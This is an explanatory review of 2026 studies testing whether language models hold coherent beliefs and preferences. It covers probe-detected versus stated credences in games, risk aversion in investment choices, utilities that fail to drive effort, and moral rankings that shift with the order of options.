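If a model's stated credence differs from the one a probe detects inside it, we need a way to decide which is its belief. Ramsey's test was how a person acts, and neither credence fits the models' actions very well. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best move given each model's internal belief about its opponent, and in about 95% of games that move had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. The models also didn't make full use of the beliefs they stated.

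The models' internal beliefs have some influence on their play. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the activity inside the networks to represent a different opponent, the models' play moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials of the simplest game, compared with 50% by chance. But a probe can find information that the model barely uses. A formula based on the opponent's past moves estimated how often the opponent plays A nearly as well as the probe did. The probe's success at this estimate is therefore weak evidence that the model has a belief about the opponent, because the past moves alone may explain it.

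Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by claiming to measure only the coherence of a model's answers. That is enough for someone who will use the answers as forecasts, but not for predicting what the model will do, since the answers may not guide its choices.

### Choosing investments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models choices between investments with different average returns and risks. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and seven downloadable models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. Each model had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first.

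Every model preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse in both respects. Their preferences were also nearly always transitive. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 86%, and all the others scored at least 95%.

All 12 models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster described each model's preferences with a utility of this form, where μ is the average return and σ is the standard deviation, both in per cent:

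U = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

A higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one investment returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen3 14B's β is about 0.003, which gives utilities of 5.2 and 7.0, so it should take the riskier one. Gemma 2 9B's β is about 0.008, which gives 3.9 and 2.0, so it should take the safer one. Someone who asks a model to invest for them may therefore get a different portfolio depending on which company's model they use. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen value of β, which showed that developers can choose a model's attitude to risk.

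The models did worst when given a third option that was worse than both of the others and so shouldn't have affected the choice between them. Buchanan and Foster scored each model by how much the odds between the original two options changed. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and 0.5 means they tripled or fell to a third. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B.

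A model can get a low score without changing which option it prefers. If it chose A over B with odds of 9 to 1, and the third option reduced this to 3 to 1, it would score 0.5 but would still usually choose A. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable, although the strength of their preferences isn't. This rule is also different from the independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries, and expected utility theory doesn't specify how often an agent should choose its second-best option. The experiment therefore supports transitivity but doesn't test independence, the most disputed axiom.

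### Preferences that don't motivate

Utilities that predict one kind of choice may not predict others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Utilities fitted to some of each model's choices correctly predicted 94% of the rest.

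Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, funding proposals, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for, and preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

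When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain why rewards failed to improve their work. The models also took the sponsor into account, writing worse entries when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. That effect may come from training against helping with harmful requests rather than from the models' own rankings.

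The result is a problem for the view that the fitted utilities are goals a model pursues, because an agent that cares much more about one outcome than another should work harder for it when effort makes it more likely. But Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. Equal effort also doesn't rule out a preference, since a conscientious translator may do equally good work for a charity she loves and one she finds dull. For now, the utilities are best seen as summaries of how a model answers a certain type of question.

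### An order made by averaging

Moral choices were less consistent than choices between investments. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They showed each model two wrongs at a time and asked which was worse. There were seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. With six levels of severity and each pair shown in both orders, there were 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

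In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking of the seven kinds. A model that chose at random within each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 sets. But there were only eight sets in which the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair.

Rankings also changed with severity, which can be reasonable. Someone might think a serious betrayal is worse than a slight injury to a stranger, but a cruel assault is worse than a minor act of disloyalty. The order of the two wrongs also mattered, which is harder to defend. When Wasson and colleagues reversed it, the ranking or its inconsistencies changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, physical harm went from the worst wrong on Grok's list to the second least bad.

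When they averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, these problems seemed to disappear. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. An invented example shows how averaging can do this:

| Probability of choosing | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as worse than cheating | 90% | 40% | 65% |
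| Cheating as worse than disloyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Harm as worse than disloyalty | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, the model usually treats harm as worse than cheating, cheating as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than harm, so its preferences form a circle. In the reversed order, the circle runs the other way. Averaging the two results gives a consistent ranking, but the model doesn't follow it in either order. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

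The high transitivity scores in Buchanan and Foster's experiment also come from averaging over two orders. The averaging probably matters less in their experiment, since they found that order decided the choice only when the investments were almost identical. But it is still a reason to check the scores for each order separately.

Neither Buchanan and Foster nor Wasson and colleagues let the models reason before choosing. None of the three studies of preferences included models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which Andrews and Sarkar tested for coherent beliefs. Reasoning greatly improved Gemma's answers about proteins, so it might also make preferences less sensitive to the order of the options. However, the protein problems had correct answers that reasoning could reach. In a moral choice, a model might reason its way to whichever answer it first leaned towards, so researchers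 would still have to reverse the order and check whether it reached the same conclusion.
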